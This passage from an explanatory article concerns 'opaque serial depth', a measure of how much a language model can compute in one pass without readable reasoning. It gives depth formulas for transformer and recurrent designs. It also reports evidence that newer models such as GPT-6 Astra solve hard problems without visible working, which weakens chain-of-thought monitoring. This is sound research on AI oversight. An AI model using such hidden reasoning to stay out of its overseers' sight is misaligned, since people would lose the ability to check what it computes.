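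These are upper bounds, because a shallower circuit might do the same computation. An upper bound is enough to rule something out. The definition also excludes enormous circuits, because otherwise a giant table of answers would make every network count as shallow.

The measure depends strongly on architecture. In the following table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the size of the vectors and C the number of reasoning steps, and constant factors are left out:

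| Architecture | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L(log T + log D) |
| Network with recurrent layers | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that passes vectors to itself instead of words | L × C(log T + log D) |
| Any of these with a lasting memory of unreadable vectors | No bound in terms of L, T, D and C |

A model's opaque serial depth can depend heavily on what people decide to count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a whole block of tokens over several rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the information passed between rounds counts as uninterpretable, and 1.1 times if it counts as interpretable.

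*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes rules meant to reduce the room for judgement. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model learned to produce human-understandable material there in its first phase of training, practically every possible output there is a token that got its meaning in that phase, and the developers haven't changed the model to treat those tokens as a different type of data. A developer can apply these rules before training starts, when the design is still easy to change.

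For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 64 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 64 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,504. Doubling the size of the vectors adds 256, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. If the same model reasoned for 1,000 steps in vectors instead of words, its depth would be about 5.5 million.

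Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Two recent models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are unusually deep for their number of layers. They find this somewhat concerning in Kimi K3, which uses a recurrent component. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra depth, which comes from long chains of very small calculations, to a flaw in their definition of depth.

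### Can limits rule out a dangerous capability?

To conclude that a model can't do something dangerous without writing out intermediate steps, a developer would have to know that the task needs more depth than a single pass provides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve some planning problems. But such results describe how the required depth grows with the size of the problem. They don't give the depth a particular plan needs, so a developer can't compare it with the 11,662 sequential operations in a single pass, which are enough for a great deal of calculation.

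The theorems also concern exact correctness, showing that a model must be wrong on some inputs. This matters when a company needs the model to be right every time, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous capability, which may require success only once. A model that solves 60% of the cases of a harmful task is dangerous even if no setting of its parameters could solve them all. Limits on a single pass also may not hold when the model writes out steps or runs programs. Complexity theory does give strong grounds for saying that a model can't do some things, such as break a sound cipher by brute force, but those grounds apply to every computer, not just transformers.

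Evidence from late 2026 weakens the practical form of the argument, which assumes that a model must write out any reasoning that a person would find hard. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its pre-release tests, models could solve harder problems than before without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For models tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

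This doesn't contradict the theorems, since nobody had proved that such problems need more depth than one pass provides. The time a student spends on a problem is a poor measure of how many steps must be done in sequence, because much of it may go into recalling methods or trying several approaches, which a network can do in parallel.

A change in depth alone also seems too small to explain the jump. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think it could still be two or three times that of OpenAI's models just before Astra, and that a deeper architecture may have contributed significantly to the decline in visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and a team at OpenAI report that some architectural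 changes and better text prediction in the first phase of training both improve reasoning without written steps. Opaque serial depth limits what a model can compute without written steps, and earlier models probably used only part of what it allowed. As training improves, a model can do more in one pass at the same depth.

Sheffield and colleagues accept this consequence. Their measure deliberately ignores most of what happens after the first phase of training, so it doesn't change if a developer trains a model to do several written steps in one pass, or if the written reasoning becomes hard to understand. They recommend reporting it alongside direct measurements of what a model can do without written reasoning.

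Pachocki and colleagues already describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a position paper Pachocki co-wrote in 2025 asked developers to evaluate and report how well others can monitor their models, and that the European Union's code of practice turns this into a filing to its AI Office. Such a filing could include both the model's opaque serial depth and its measured ability without written steps. A low opaque serial depth supports the claim that very long computations must leave a written trace. The measured ability shows how hard a problem the model can already solve without leaving one, and the developer has to measure it again for every new model.
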